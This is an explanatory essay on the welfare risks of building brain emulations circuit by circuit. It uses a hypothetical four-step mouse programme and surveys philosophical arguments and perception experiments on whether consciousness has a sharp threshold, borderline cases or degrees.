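# Vague or Graded Consciousness and the Welfare Cost of Building Brain Emulations Part by Part

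## Emulating a brain in steps, and why a missing threshold matters

Brain emulation is the attempt to rebuild a particular brain as a computer model, part by part, so that the model works the way the brain does. Most of the field's open problems concern data and computing, but one is ethical. A mouse can suffer, and if a faithful enough model of its brain could suffer too, the people who build such models need some way to estimate how much harm each stage of the work might do. These models are usually built one circuit at a time, which makes it hard to say at which stage the possibility of suffering becomes serious.

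### What counts as an emulation

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation", though people often use the two words interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

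In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation, at minimum, to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other), distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale of individual nerve impulses. A model can meet these requirements and still be inaccurate.

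The fruit fly is the best case so far. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model with about 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. They tuned a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, and 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments. But the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and the model leaves out most of the chemical signals that shift a brain from one state to another. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it does not fly, learn or court. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human one.

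A mouse brain is much harder to emulate than a fly's. It has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many, and a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, compared with 0.04. The largest dense wiring map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre. Microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly 1% of the total, and because tissue scatters light they cannot pick out single cells much deeper than about a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a mouse emulation would have to infer what most neurons do from their wiring and chemistry. Computing power is less of an obstacle than data, although the survey and its web edition differ at least fifty-fold on how much a whole mouse brain needs (about 0.1 petaflops in one, 5 to 10 in the other).

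A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,200 times as many. Researchers at Fudan University have already run a model with that many neurons, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of real speed, but it is still very far from an emulation of a human brain. Schons calls it basic because the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have.

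### Why build in parts

Data on mammalian brains come one region at a time, so modellers work the same way. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute modelled a piece of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones so that the edges would not distort the activity. They fed the model simulated signals from the thalamus, which relays most sensory information to the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, and compared its responses with recordings from living mice. Three years later another group found that some of the model's electrical patterns did not match the recordings, and improved the match by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback connections. Such a fault would be far harder to find in a model of a whole brain, where every region affects every other.

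A component-first roadmap extends this practice to the entire brain. Researchers emulate separate circuits, or fragments, and join them in integration steps until the brain is complete. Zanichelli and colleagues instead recommend finishing whole emulations of small animals before scaling up, but anyone who wanted to emulate a mouse brain and had only today's regional models would probably join those together.

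Building the emulation in steps also looks kinder. The first run of an untested whole-brain model would contain something like a complete mouse, with every wiring and tuning error still in place, and nobody could rule out that it was in severe distress. Mistakes seem safer in a model of a few thousand neurons, because the builders could fix them and stop before the model became something they could hurt. This assumes that there is a threshold at which that happens. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals, whose moral status he considers uncertain. A complete simulated mouse is easy enough to compare with a living one, but the nearest living counterpart of a fragment is a slice of tissue in a dish, and most people have no settled view about what they owe to that.

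### Consciousness, valence and expected cost

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, as in pleasure or pain. Suffering requires both, but a system might in principle have consciousness without valence, for example if it saw a patch of grey and felt neither good nor bad about it.

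The expected welfare cost of a run (one execution of a model, for a stated length of simulated time) is the probability that the run involves suffering multiplied by the amount of suffering if it does:

expected welfare cost = p × S

The probability p is the chance that the model is conscious multiplied by the chance that it suffers if it is. In an invented example, a one-hour run has a 2% chance of being conscious and a 25% chance of suffering if it is, so p is 0.5%. If the suffering would last the whole hour at a tenth of the intensity of severe mouse pain, S is equivalent to six minutes of that severe pain. The expected suffering is then equivalent to 1.8 seconds of severe pain, which is very little for one run but adds up to 500 hours over a million runs.

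Philosophers dispute whether software could be conscious at all, and that doubt lowers p for every fragment and for the finished brain alike. Theories of consciousness also disagree about which parts of a brain an experience needs, and four views bear directly on a plan that adds parts in order:

- On the recurrent processing view, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, experience arises when neurons in a sensory region signal back to the neurons that feed them, so that activity circulates locally instead of passing straight through.
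- A second view requires sustained loops between the cortex and the thalamus. A piece of cortex on its own would feel nothing, however busy it was.
- Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, holds that information becomes conscious when a network spanning the brain broadcasts it, making it available to memory, planning and action together.
- Researchers such as Jaak Panksepp and Björn Merker look to the brainstem, which keeps an animal awake and regulates its body. Basic feelings such as pain and hunger begin in these old systems, on this view, and the cortex elaborates them.

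All four conditions come in degrees. Few or many neurons can signal back, and a broadcast can reach half the cortex or all of it.

### An invented mouse programme

Suppose a laboratory sets out to emulate one mouse in four integration steps. The neuron counts are rounded working figures from studies of real mice.

| Step | What runs | Neurons | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cortical column | 6,500 | Local circuits that signal back on themselves |
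| 2 | A patch of cortex joined to its part of the thalamus | 250,000 | Loops between cortex and thalamus |
| 3 | The whole cortex and thalamus | 10 million | Long-range connections across the cortex |
| 4 | The whole brain with a simulated body | 70 million | The brainstem, and a body for it to regulate |

A cortical column is a narrow cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers of the cortex. In the part of a mouse's cortex that handles touch, each whisker has its own column. Lefort, Tomm and colleagues, in *The Excitatory Neuronal Network of the C2 Barrel Column*, counted the cells in one of these, which was about 300 micrometres across. Their layer-by-layer estimates add up to 5,730 excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire, and 744 inhibitory ones, which restrain them. Columns elsewhere would have different totals, since Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013),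 in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, found that the number of neurons beneath a given area of surface varies 4.5-fold across the mouse cortex. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether columns function as units; the review *Excitatory neuronal connectivity in the barrel cortex* cites one paper that called them a structure without function. A column is a convenient size to build, but there is no strong reason to expect anything about experience to change when an emulation reaches the column's boundary.

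Step 2 uses the size of the Allen Institute's visual model, about 231,000 neurons, and adds about 20,000 in the thalamus, in proportion to the size of the two regions. *Cortical Representation of Touch in Silico* (Huang, Zeldenrust and Celikel, 2022) describes a model of roughly this kind, covering the upper layers of the whisker area and its thalamic input, and the code runs on a desktop computer. In both of these models the thalamus only supplies input, whereas in the hypothetical step 2 the cortex also sends signals back to the thalamus, which is the feature that matters on the thalamic view.

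The neuron count for step 3 is the least certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 8.6 million neurons for the mouse neocortex. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, estimated 19.1 million for the same region before rescaling their figures to fit older counts, and 1.8 million for the thalamus. They suspect their method overcounts in some places but think part of the excess is real. Cortex and thalamus together could therefore hold 10 to 21 million neurons, and the table uses the low end.

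The number of neurons in a whole mouse brain depends on the strain. The usual figure of 70 million comes from Swiss mice, while *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million for the C57BL/6 strain, counted with the same method. Most of the neurons added at step 4 are in the cerebellum, which has between 42 and 52 million and is not central to any of the four views. The brainstem, which on one view matters more than everything added before it, accounts for a small share. So neuron counts are useful for describing the steps but a poor guide to how much each one matters for welfare.

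### Three claims about where experience begins

Many people would say that a lone column feels nothing but that an emulated mouse with a body might feel something. Something apparently changes between the two, and people often treat three separate claims about that change as one.

One possibility is that there is a sharp threshold and nobody knows where it lies. Similarly, a higher rate of income tax begins at an exact income, even for someone who has never looked up the rates. If experience is like this, some particular addition to the model turns it on, and better science might reveal which one.

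Another claim is that some systems are borderline cases, neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious. *Explaining vague language* (2024) illustrates borderline cases with tallness. Somebody may know the exact height of a woman called Gloria and still be unsure whether she counts as tall, and measuring her again would not help. *From Quantifying Vagueness To Pan-niftyism* (2021) calls such cases "inquiry resistant" and includes consciousness among the concepts that could be vague.

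"Borderline" does not mean "unknown", as a comparison in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) shows. Someone who hears that nobody knows whether Ethel is short learns nothing about her height, but someone who hears that she is borderline short learns roughly how tall she is. Likewise, a finding that the step 2 model was borderline conscious would be a finding about the model, rather than a failure to reach one.

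The third claim is that consciousness comes in degrees. Two radios can both be on while one is louder than the other. Similarly, a mouse might be definitely conscious but less conscious than a person, and the step 3 model might be definitely conscious but less conscious than the step 4 model.

A property can be vague without coming in degrees, or the reverse. Being in a room is vague, since a person standing in the doorway is a borderline case, but it doesn't come in degrees, since nobody well inside the room is more in it than anybody else. A light on a dimmer switch that clicks on before it brightens has degrees of brightness but a sharp start.

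Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's rule is to give its emulation the same protections as living mice, starting at the first conscious step. If consciousness has a sharp threshold, the rule picks out a definite step, even if the laboratory has to guess which one. If consciousness also comes in degrees, the rule still picks out a step but is crude, because the first conscious step might involve very little experience. If consciousness is vague, the rule may not pick out any step.

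A review board that looked only for the moment when experience begins could then approve an entire mouse brain without ever having decided to, because no single step would look like the one to refuse. Finer steps would make this worse. If the laboratory joined a thousand neurons at a time, it would need about 70,000 joins to get from the column to the whole brain. The board could also make the reverse mistake and ban the column because no line separates it from the mouse. Using expected welfare cost avoids both errors, because it requires a probability and an amount of suffering at every step but no dividing line. Borderline cases are still a problem, though. A probability of suffering normally measures uncertainty about a fact, and if the step 2 model is a true borderline case, there may be no fact for the laboratory to be uncertain about.

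## Is there a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems?

The laboratory's step 2 model, a patch of cortex joined to its part of the thalamus, can be a true borderline case only if consciousness allows borderline cases. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends on physical facts about brains, and that because those facts vary gradually, consciousness must have borderline cases, as baldness does. Others find this hard to make sense of, because they think an experience, however dim, is either there or it isn't.

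### Four possible answers

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, points out that either nothing is conscious, everything is, some systems are and others aren't with a sharp line between them, or there are borderline cases. He argues that naturalists, who think consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes, should accept borderline cases because the alternatives are worse.

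People who hold that nothing is conscious usually mean that the philosophers' concept of consciousness carries false assumptions, for example that experience is immaterial or that nobody can be wrong about their own. They will still want a word for whatever distinguishes a person in pain from a stone. Schwitzgebel offers "quasi-consciousness", meaning whichever scientifically useful property all the clear cases have and all the clear non-cases lack. They then face the same question of whether there is a sharp line between systems that have this property and systems that don't.

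Panpsychists, who think that even electrons are conscious, face this question too, because they have to decide which combinations of particles form a further conscious subject. If every combination does, each particle in a person's body belongs to so many subjects that the number has about 10^79 digits, and most of those subjects are scattered across the universe. Most panpsychists would rather count a mouse as a subject but not the combination of a mouse's ear and a distant cloud, so they also need a boundary, sharp or vague. A panpsychist on the laboratory's review board would still have to decide whether 6,500 simulated neurons form one subject that could suffer.

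### Having enough of something

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness is like baldness on nearly every naturalistic theory. Whether a man is bald depends on how much hair he has, and on these theories a system is conscious if it has enough of some feature that also comes in amounts. By contrast, setting aside quantum superposition, the electron in a hydrogen atom is either in its lowest energy state or in some other one, with nothing in between.

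Global workspace theorists, for instance, have no reason to pick an exact number of regions that a broadcast must reach, or an exact time it must last. Other researchers look to particular kinds of learning, such as connecting two events separated by a gap, and have no reason to pick an exact length for the gap.

The same goes for the loops between cortex and thalamus in step 2 of the mouse programme. There is a sharp difference between having no returning connections and having one. But hardly anybody thinks a single returning synapse could produce an experience, so anyone who ties experience to these loops has to require enough of them, and the theory doesn't fix an exact number.

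### If experience arrived all at once

A gradual change can have an abrupt effect. A wooden beam bends a little more with each added weight until it snaps. Perhaps consciousness also appears suddenly, once a brain's workspace or feedback loops reach a critical size.

Schwitzgebel cautions that water does not freeze in an instant, and that someone who looked closely enough would find in-between states. If there can be no borderline cases of consciousness, even for a millisecond, then its boundary must be sharper than that of any ordinary process in the brain. Emulating a brain in software doesn't obviously provide such a boundary, because although a connection is either in the model's wiring or not, the activity it supports still takes time to build up and spreads by degrees.

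Schwitzgebel's main objection to a sharp line is a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together: it becomes hard, holds a shape and can support a coin. If consciousness began in the same way, many features of thought, behaviour and brain activity should change together whenever it began. Sometimes they do, and Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions in the brain are common and important. But people have experiences during both REM and non-REM sleep, so experience does not generally start on waking. Under anaesthesia, different networks change at different times. Nobody has found a moment in foetal development when everything changes at once, and animals' capacities form something close to a continuum. A defender of the sharp line needs every transition to be abrupt, since a single gradual one would produce a borderline case.

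A defender of a sharp line could instead say that consciousness switches on abruptly while little else changes. Schwitzgebel rejects this view because it separates consciousness from the processes that were supposed to explain it, and from the reports and brain measurements that scientists use to detect it. He also objects that it leaves consciousness with almost no influence on what anyone does.

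These two versions lead to different expectations for the mouse programme. Suppose the laboratory adds a thousand neurons at a time and the model becomes conscious at the 5,000th join, when it has about five million neurons. If consciousness brings other changes, the builders should see several measures jump together at that join, and might see them fall back if they undid the join. If consciousness brings no other changes, the 5,000th join will look just like the 4,999th, and a model with a great deal of experience could be running before anyone had a reason to suspect it was conscious.

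### If experience began as a speck

The jump from non-conscious to conscious could also be tiny. Schwitzgebel compares it to having money. Someone with one penny is barely better off than someone with nothing, but the line between having money and having none is still sharp. A sea anemone might have the equivalent of $1.50 of consciousness and a human being millions. Similarly, a person's visual field could shrink to a single grey dot, which then disappears.

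If experience starts this way, one join in the mouse programme gives the model a very faint experience, instruments detect nothing unusual, and later joins make the experience richer. This view fits the evidence much better than a sudden onset of rich experience does, because nobody would expect such a faint experience to have large effects.

Schwitzgebel objects that nothing plausibly experiences only the speck. A lizard sees well, so if it is conscious, its visual experience should have some of the detail that its eyes pick up. The same goes for ants and snails. The philosopher David Chalmers extended this reasoning to a thermostat, whose simple distinction between too cold and warm enough might come with a very simple experience. So the defender must either attribute the speck to something about as simple as a thermostat, which is close to panpsychism, or say that some animal with rich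 senses experiences only a single dot.

The same reasoning applies to the cortical column in step 1. Real columns in the whisker area respond differently to different whisker movements. If the simulated column is conscious, it would be odd for it to experience a single dot and none of that detail. If the dot belongs instead to something much simpler than a column, then neuroscientists have been running minimally conscious software for years.

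But this objection assumes that experience is about as detailed as the processing behind it, which can be questioned. Schwitzgebel himself cites the standard view that people usually don't consciously see a picture flashed for 30 milliseconds and then covered, yet it can influence what they do later. If brains do that much without experience, a model with rich processing might experience only a small part of it, so a speck of experience is harder to rule out than a sudden flood.

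### The case for sharpness

The main reason for believing in a sharp line is that nobody can imagine a borderline case. Schwitzgebel once felt this strongly. In his 2009 blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he wrote that he could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, making it vague whether the bottle was inside, but could not see how it could be vague whether a being has experience.

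Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He argues that to grasp a vague concept, a person must be able to picture a series of cases that runs from clear non-cases through borderline ones to clear cases, with some feature changing gradually along the way. For baldness, the feature is the amount of hair. Antony thinks no feature can play that role for consciousness. Having a point of view can't, because anything that has one is already conscious. Feedback loops and firing rates can't either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral between theories, and someone can understand it without believing that either has anything to do with consciousness.

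Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argued that if our concept of consciousness is sharp, and rightly so, then common versions of familiar theories of consciousness are false. These include the identity theory, which holds that conscious states are brain states, and functionalism, which holds that they are states with a certain causal role. Functionalism is one of the main reasons for thinking that software could be conscious, so the intuition that consciousness is sharp counts against the usual case for conscious emulations as well as against borderline conscious ones.

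*Vagueness and Zombies* (Simon, 2017) gives a more elaborate argument. It starts from the requirement that every borderline case have a positive description that lets a fully competent speaker see why the case is borderline. "Five foot ten" is such a description for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men. "A glass of three parts water and one part of a lookalike liquid" is one for "water", assuming the word names a particular substance. Merely calling a case borderline would not count, because that would not explain why it is borderline.

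His other premise is that zombies, beings physically identical to people but with no experience, are conceivable. Most philosophers who find zombies conceivable do not think any exist, but think that no one could deduce from a complete physical description of a person, by reasoning alone, that the person is conscious.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A borderline case of consciousness is not definitely a zombie. So anyone who had a positive description of a borderline case could deduce from it, given the rules for using the words, that something is not definitely a zombie.
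2. If zombies are conceivable, nobody could deduce this from any physical description, however complete.
3. So no physical description is a positive description of a borderline case.
4. Descriptions in terms of experience do no better. "Either in pain or feeling nothing, and it is vague which" only moves the problem to pain. Falling asleep, or straining to hear a fading tone, is compatible with an exact cut-off that nobody notices.
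5. So there are no positive descriptions of borderline cases, and therefore no borderline cases.

For the mouse programme, this means that the laboratory could publish every connection in the step 2 model and every impulse it fired, and readers still couldn't work out from the data that the model was borderline conscious. Simon takes this as a reason to think that the model isn't borderline conscious.

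He also says the argument might fail if positive descriptions exist but need concepts that nobody has developed yet. This could happen if, for example, Russellian monism is true. Russellian monists think that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself.

### Replies to the sharpness intuition

Schwitzgebel answers that it is impossible to imagine a borderline state from the inside, as people ask, because that means imagining what the state is like, and there is nothing it is definitely like. Anyone who succeeds in imagining something has therefore imagined a definite experience instead of a borderline one. He compares this to searching for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only the definitely bald. A schoolchild might similarly object to imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep, which would be a bad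 reason to think the mathematics contradictory.

He grants Antony and Simon that people's grasp of the concept may be poor, but denies that this settles what consciousness is like. In 1500 people could talk about gold and living things without knowing much about what either was. They might well have thought that gold shades into lead and that life has a sharp boundary, but gold turned out to have the sharper boundary. If scientists had the right theory of consciousness, they could point to particular borderline cases, and the idea of such cases might come to seem ordinary.

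In *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023), Geoffrey Hall gives a different reply, based on the logic of vagueness. Papineau (2022), in a review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, credits Hall with exploring how vagueness in a state might make people's knowledge of it vague too. If it is vague whether a state is conscious, it may also be vague whether anyone knows what the state is like, so nobody could definitely know a borderline case from the inside. Papineau makes a similar point about imagination. Imagining an experience sympathetically means putting oneself in a state resembling it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would be at best a borderline success.

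These replies are good. They show that people would be unable to imagine borderline cases even if there were some, so failing to imagine them is weak evidence that there are none. But the replies don't provide evidence that borderline cases exist, which has to come from the graded basis of consciousness and from the problems with the alternatives.

The strength of Simon's argument depends largely on why a competent speaker should be able to recognise every borderline case. If the word "conscious" refers to a brain process that science has yet to identify, the description that would settle whether a case is borderline might mean nothing to anyone now. Simon allows that the rules for using the word may have features nobody yet understands, which makes his conclusion less secure than his argument suggests.

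### From precision to panpsychism

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, also rejects borderline cases of consciousness, but he objects to sharp lines between brains as much as Schwitzgebel does. He targets the combination of property dualism and the linguistic theory of vagueness. Property dualists think that consciousness is a real property over and above the physical ones, and that laws of nature link the two. On the linguistic theory, the world itself is never vague, and borderline cases arise only because people have never settled exactly how to use a word. For example, "bald" is vague because several exact hair counts would each be an acceptable cutoff.

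Many dualists also think that introspection reveals the nature of consciousness. If it does, then as Schwitzgebel explains Goff's reasoning, anyone who has the concept should be able to work out, just by thinking, every acceptable way of making "conscious" precise. That is easy enough with "bald", but there seem to be no candidates for "conscious", so on this reasoning the word is not vague.

Goff then adds the common-sense belief that some large objects are conscious and others aren't. It follows that the laws linking matter to experience are perfectly precise, and that a slight change to one particle could determine whether an object feels anything. Goff finds this deeply implausible and concludes that these dualists should become panpsychists. In the mouse programme, such precise laws would mean that one synapse out of billions could make the whole model conscious.

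Schwitzgebel doubts the step about sharpenings, because someone can know the essence of a thing without knowing its borderline cases. A chemist, for example, may know that gold is the element with 79 protons but not know how to classify an atom halfway through splitting.

### Why Tye changed his mind

Michael Tye has argued both for and against vague consciousness. In the 1990s he defended it with the example of a tone that fades until the listener can't tell whether there is any sound. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he presents a paradox. If consciousness is physical, it must be vague, because every plausible physical basis for it is vague. But it can't be vague, because nobody can conceive of a borderline case.

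Tye seems to have changed his mind partly because he stopped believing in his own examples of borderline consciousness. He came to think that a person who wakes up groggy is having an experience with hazy content, and that a person straining to hear a tone that has stopped is hearing silence, which is also an experience. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a summary that Tye checked in 2025, notes that he supports the point about silence with a 2023 finding that silences produce the same illusions about duration as sounds do.

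He also could not find a physical property that was sharp without being arbitrary. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested that consciousness goes with brain rhythms of roughly 40 cycles a second. Infinitely many exact ranges fit "roughly 40", and there is no reason to choose one over the others.

Tye's solution is a sharp property he calls "consciousness*", which has no content and belongs to the smallest particles of matter. Quarks have it but are not conscious, because they represent nothing. When particles form a system with the right kind of workspace, consciousness* passes to the system's states, and what those states represent determines what the experience is like. In the 2021 book, ordinary consciousness can still have borderline cases, because it is vague what some states represent. According to Closer To Truth, he now says that consciousness itself is on or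 off, and that only what people are conscious of can be borderline.

Reviewers noticed that the transfer reintroduces vagueness. Mendelovici and Bourget (2023), in their review *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, point out that it can be vague whether particles form the right kind of workspace, so it should also be vague whether the system has consciousness*. Papineau makes much the same point and thinks Tye would have done better to accept that consciousness is vague. The problem matters for the mouse programme because its third step gradually builds long-range connections across the cortex. Halfway through, it might be unclear whether the model has a workspace, and Tye's theory would then not settle whether the model is conscious.

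Mendelovici and Bourget also point out that a materialist doesn't have to accept vague consciousness, because materialist theories can be made exact. For example, consciousness might be neural rhythms between 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 cycles a second and nothing outside that range. Such a theory would be arbitrary and hard to believe, since nobody could explain why experience stops at the edge of the range, and a tiny physical difference would produce a very large difference in experience. But it is consistent, which bears on Schwitzgebel's argument because it shows that a graded basis doesn't strictly imply a vague boundary.

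Schwitzgebel argues in the blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) that the two sides of Tye's paradox deserve unequal weight. The case for vagueness is about as strong as the case for ordinary materialism, while Tye himself calls the failure to conceive of borderline cases only "prima facie evidence" of sharpness. This weighting seems right for anyone who is already a materialist.

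### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers proposed another argument about gradual change in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), this one about whether software could be conscious at all. It is a major support for the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Surgeons replace Dave's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, until nothing biological remains. He calls the result Robot. If Robot feels nothing because it is silicon, then Dave's experience must have disappeared during the replacement, and Chalmers thinks there are only two ways this could have happened.

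Consciousness might vanish suddenly, so that a single chip makes the difference between vivid experience and none. Chalmers rejects this because it would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other, at an arbitrary point. If consciousness fades instead, somebody in the middle of the series, whom he calls Joe, sees murky colours and hears a faint rumble. But Joe's brain works just as Dave's does, so he says, and apparently believes, that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud. It would be very strange for a rational person to be so wrong about his own experience. Since both possibilities look absurd, Chalmers concludes that Robot is conscious.

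Sebastián and Martínez (2024) defend sudden disappearance with a mathematical example, which Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes. Let *H* be the vividness of experience, and let *L* stand for the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness changes over time at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

and settles where this rate is zero. At *L* = 0 there is a stable level at *H* = 1. As *L* falls, this level sinks smoothly to about 0.71, which it reaches at *L* = −1/4. Below that there is no stable level except zero, so the experience collapses. The equation has another consequence, which matters for anyone building a brain up. A system that starts with no experience stays that way until *L* rises above 0, so experience would switch on at a higher neuron count than the one at which it switches off. Mogensen objects that Sebastián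 and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that even here vividness passes through every value on its way to zero, and that how fast it does so depends on further assumptions.

Mogensen's own solution relies on vague boundaries. If consciousness is essentially a kind of brain activity, as water is essentially H₂O, then as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the activity counts as *brain* activity. He compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but determinate that no bronze of anyone else does. Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience. So Joe is never a conscious person who has murky experiences but reports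 vivid ones, and no single chip takes anyone from definitely having experience to definitely having none.

Epistemicists think that even vague words have exact boundaries, though nobody can know where they are. On this view, one chip does end the experience. Mogensen thinks epistemicists can accept this, and gives the example of a sentence about bright yellow socks rewritten in fainter and fainter pencil. Eventually the writing is too faint to be a sentence, but until then the socks it describes are as bright as ever.

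In earlier work that Schwitzgebel discusses, Papineau argued for a further kind of indeterminacy. Papineau imagines an Inuit word for whale oil at the time when a petroleum product that looked and worked the same first arrived. Probably nothing had settled whether the word meant a substance or anything with that appearance and use, and therefore whether it covered the new product. Papineau thinks it may be similarly unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a neural property or a functional one. If so, it could be indeterminate whether even a perfect emulation of a whole mouse is conscious, however many neurons it has. Schwitzgebel sees little room for this, because he thinks the word picks out an obvious property that all experiences share.

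### What holism would mean for a brain built in parts

Mogensen's reply also needs an assumption he calls neural holism. On this view, the parts of a brain that handle sight or sound produce experience only as part of a larger pattern of activity that ties together many populations of neurons. Without this assumption, if the surgeons replaced all of Dave's visual neurons first and left the rest alone, we would naturally expect Joe to hear the crowd and see nothing, while insisting that he can see. Chalmers's argument relies on how bizarre this kind of error would be. If neural holism is true, Joe can't lose his sight and definitely keep his hearing. Either he has the whole experience, or he has none of it, or it is indeterminate which of the two is the case.

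He offers two main reasons to take holism seriously. It would explain why a person's sights, sounds and feelings at any moment belong to one overall experience, and it fits global workspace theory. Evidence for Lamme's recurrent processing theory counts against holism, because on that theory local activity could be enough for an experience. In the working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) wrote that he was confident consciousness has vague boundaries but went back and forth on whether he could believe holism.

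For a component-first roadmap, this disagreement matters more than the one about vagueness. If Lamme is right, experience could be built up stream by stream. A cortical column already has some of the local feedback he describes, and each later step might add more experience. If holism is right, a column that would help a living mouse feel a touch on its whisker would feel nothing on its own, and neither would most separately emulated circuits, however accurate they were. The risk would be concentrated in the steps that connect regions, mainly step 3, and a great deal of experience might appear fairly quickly.

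However, holism doesn't rule out consciousness in every fragment, because it has no minimum size for a whole. A patch of cortex connected in a loop with the thalamus integrates different populations of neurons, so it might count as a small whole. Integration also comes in degrees, so the vagueness remains even if it arises later in construction.

Mogensen's picture of replacement also doesn't apply neatly to construction. In his series the pattern of activity stays the same and only the material changes, which is why Joe can't have any experience except Dave's. The mouse programme keeps the material the same but changes the pattern, so a half-built cortex could have a different and simpler experience than a finished one. A borderline model might be a borderline case of severe pain or of something very mild, and holism alone doesn't settle which.

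If Mogensen's argument works, a major reason for thinking that software can be conscious is weaker than it looked, and the probability of suffering should come down somewhat at every step, for the column and the whole mouse alike. He claims only to have shown that Chalmers's argument can be resisted, not that software can't be conscious.

### How strong the case against a sharp line is

The case against a sharp line depends most on the claim that consciousness comes only from physical or functional organisation. The rest of the argument rests largely on the fact that this organisation comes in degrees, so a sharp line would have to fall at an arbitrary point. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases can reverse his argument and conclude that ordinary naturalism is false. That is a reasonable response for a convinced dualist.

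Most people who worry about emulations think that functional organisation is what matters for consciousness. Chalmers agrees, but unlike Schwitzgebel he thinks that consciousness has no borderline cases. On his view, a silicon brain with the right organisation would be conscious because of laws of nature over and above physics. Anyone who finds this position plausible should take seriously the possibility of a sharp threshold in the mouse programme.

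A sudden flood of experience that always brings many other changes with it fits the evidence badly. A sudden speck of experience is more plausible, and an exact but arbitrary boundary can't be refuted, only judged unlikely. Epistemicists would say that "conscious" has an exact boundary because every vague word does. Schwitzgebel replies that the boundary would then be like that of "green", with nothing important happening at it and no way to find it. For the laboratory, that is almost the same as having no boundary. Most naturalists reasonably think borderline cases are more likely than a sharp line, but a review board shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

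The argument also does not show that any particular model is borderline. Schwitzgebel claims only that borderline consciousness probably occurs somewhere, and declines to commit to any example. The mouse programme's steps are large. The third multiplies the number of neurons by 40, so it is possible that the step 2 model definitely lacks experience, the step 3 model definitely has it, and all the borderline cases are among the partial models built in between.

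## What brain experiments show about sudden and gradual transitions

Over more than twenty years of measuring how experiences begin and end, experimenters have found some abrupt transitions and some gradual ones. But nearly all of their subjects had complete brains, and the experimenters changed the brains' input or state. The hypothetical mouse laboratory changes which parts a brain has, so a review board can't apply these results to it directly.

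### Seeing a word or missing it

In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images when it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used this effect to test whether a missed word fades from awareness or disappears all at once. Ten people watched a stream of letter strings in which the first target was XOOX or OXXO and the second was one of four French number words. They rated how visible the number word had been on a 21-point scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". When the blink was strongest, people mostly used the two ends of the scale. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

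Sergent and Dehaene also tried masking, in which a second image appears so soon after the target that it makes the target harder to see. Ten people rated the same kind of target on the same scale, and this time their ratings were graded. A third experiment combined the two techniques and produced a mixture of the two patterns.

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues argued against a clear transition between unconscious and conscious perception in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (2006). They showed 14 people masked patterns of lines for 12 to 96 milliseconds and had them rate what they saw as "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" or "clear experience". Ratings rose gradually with display time.

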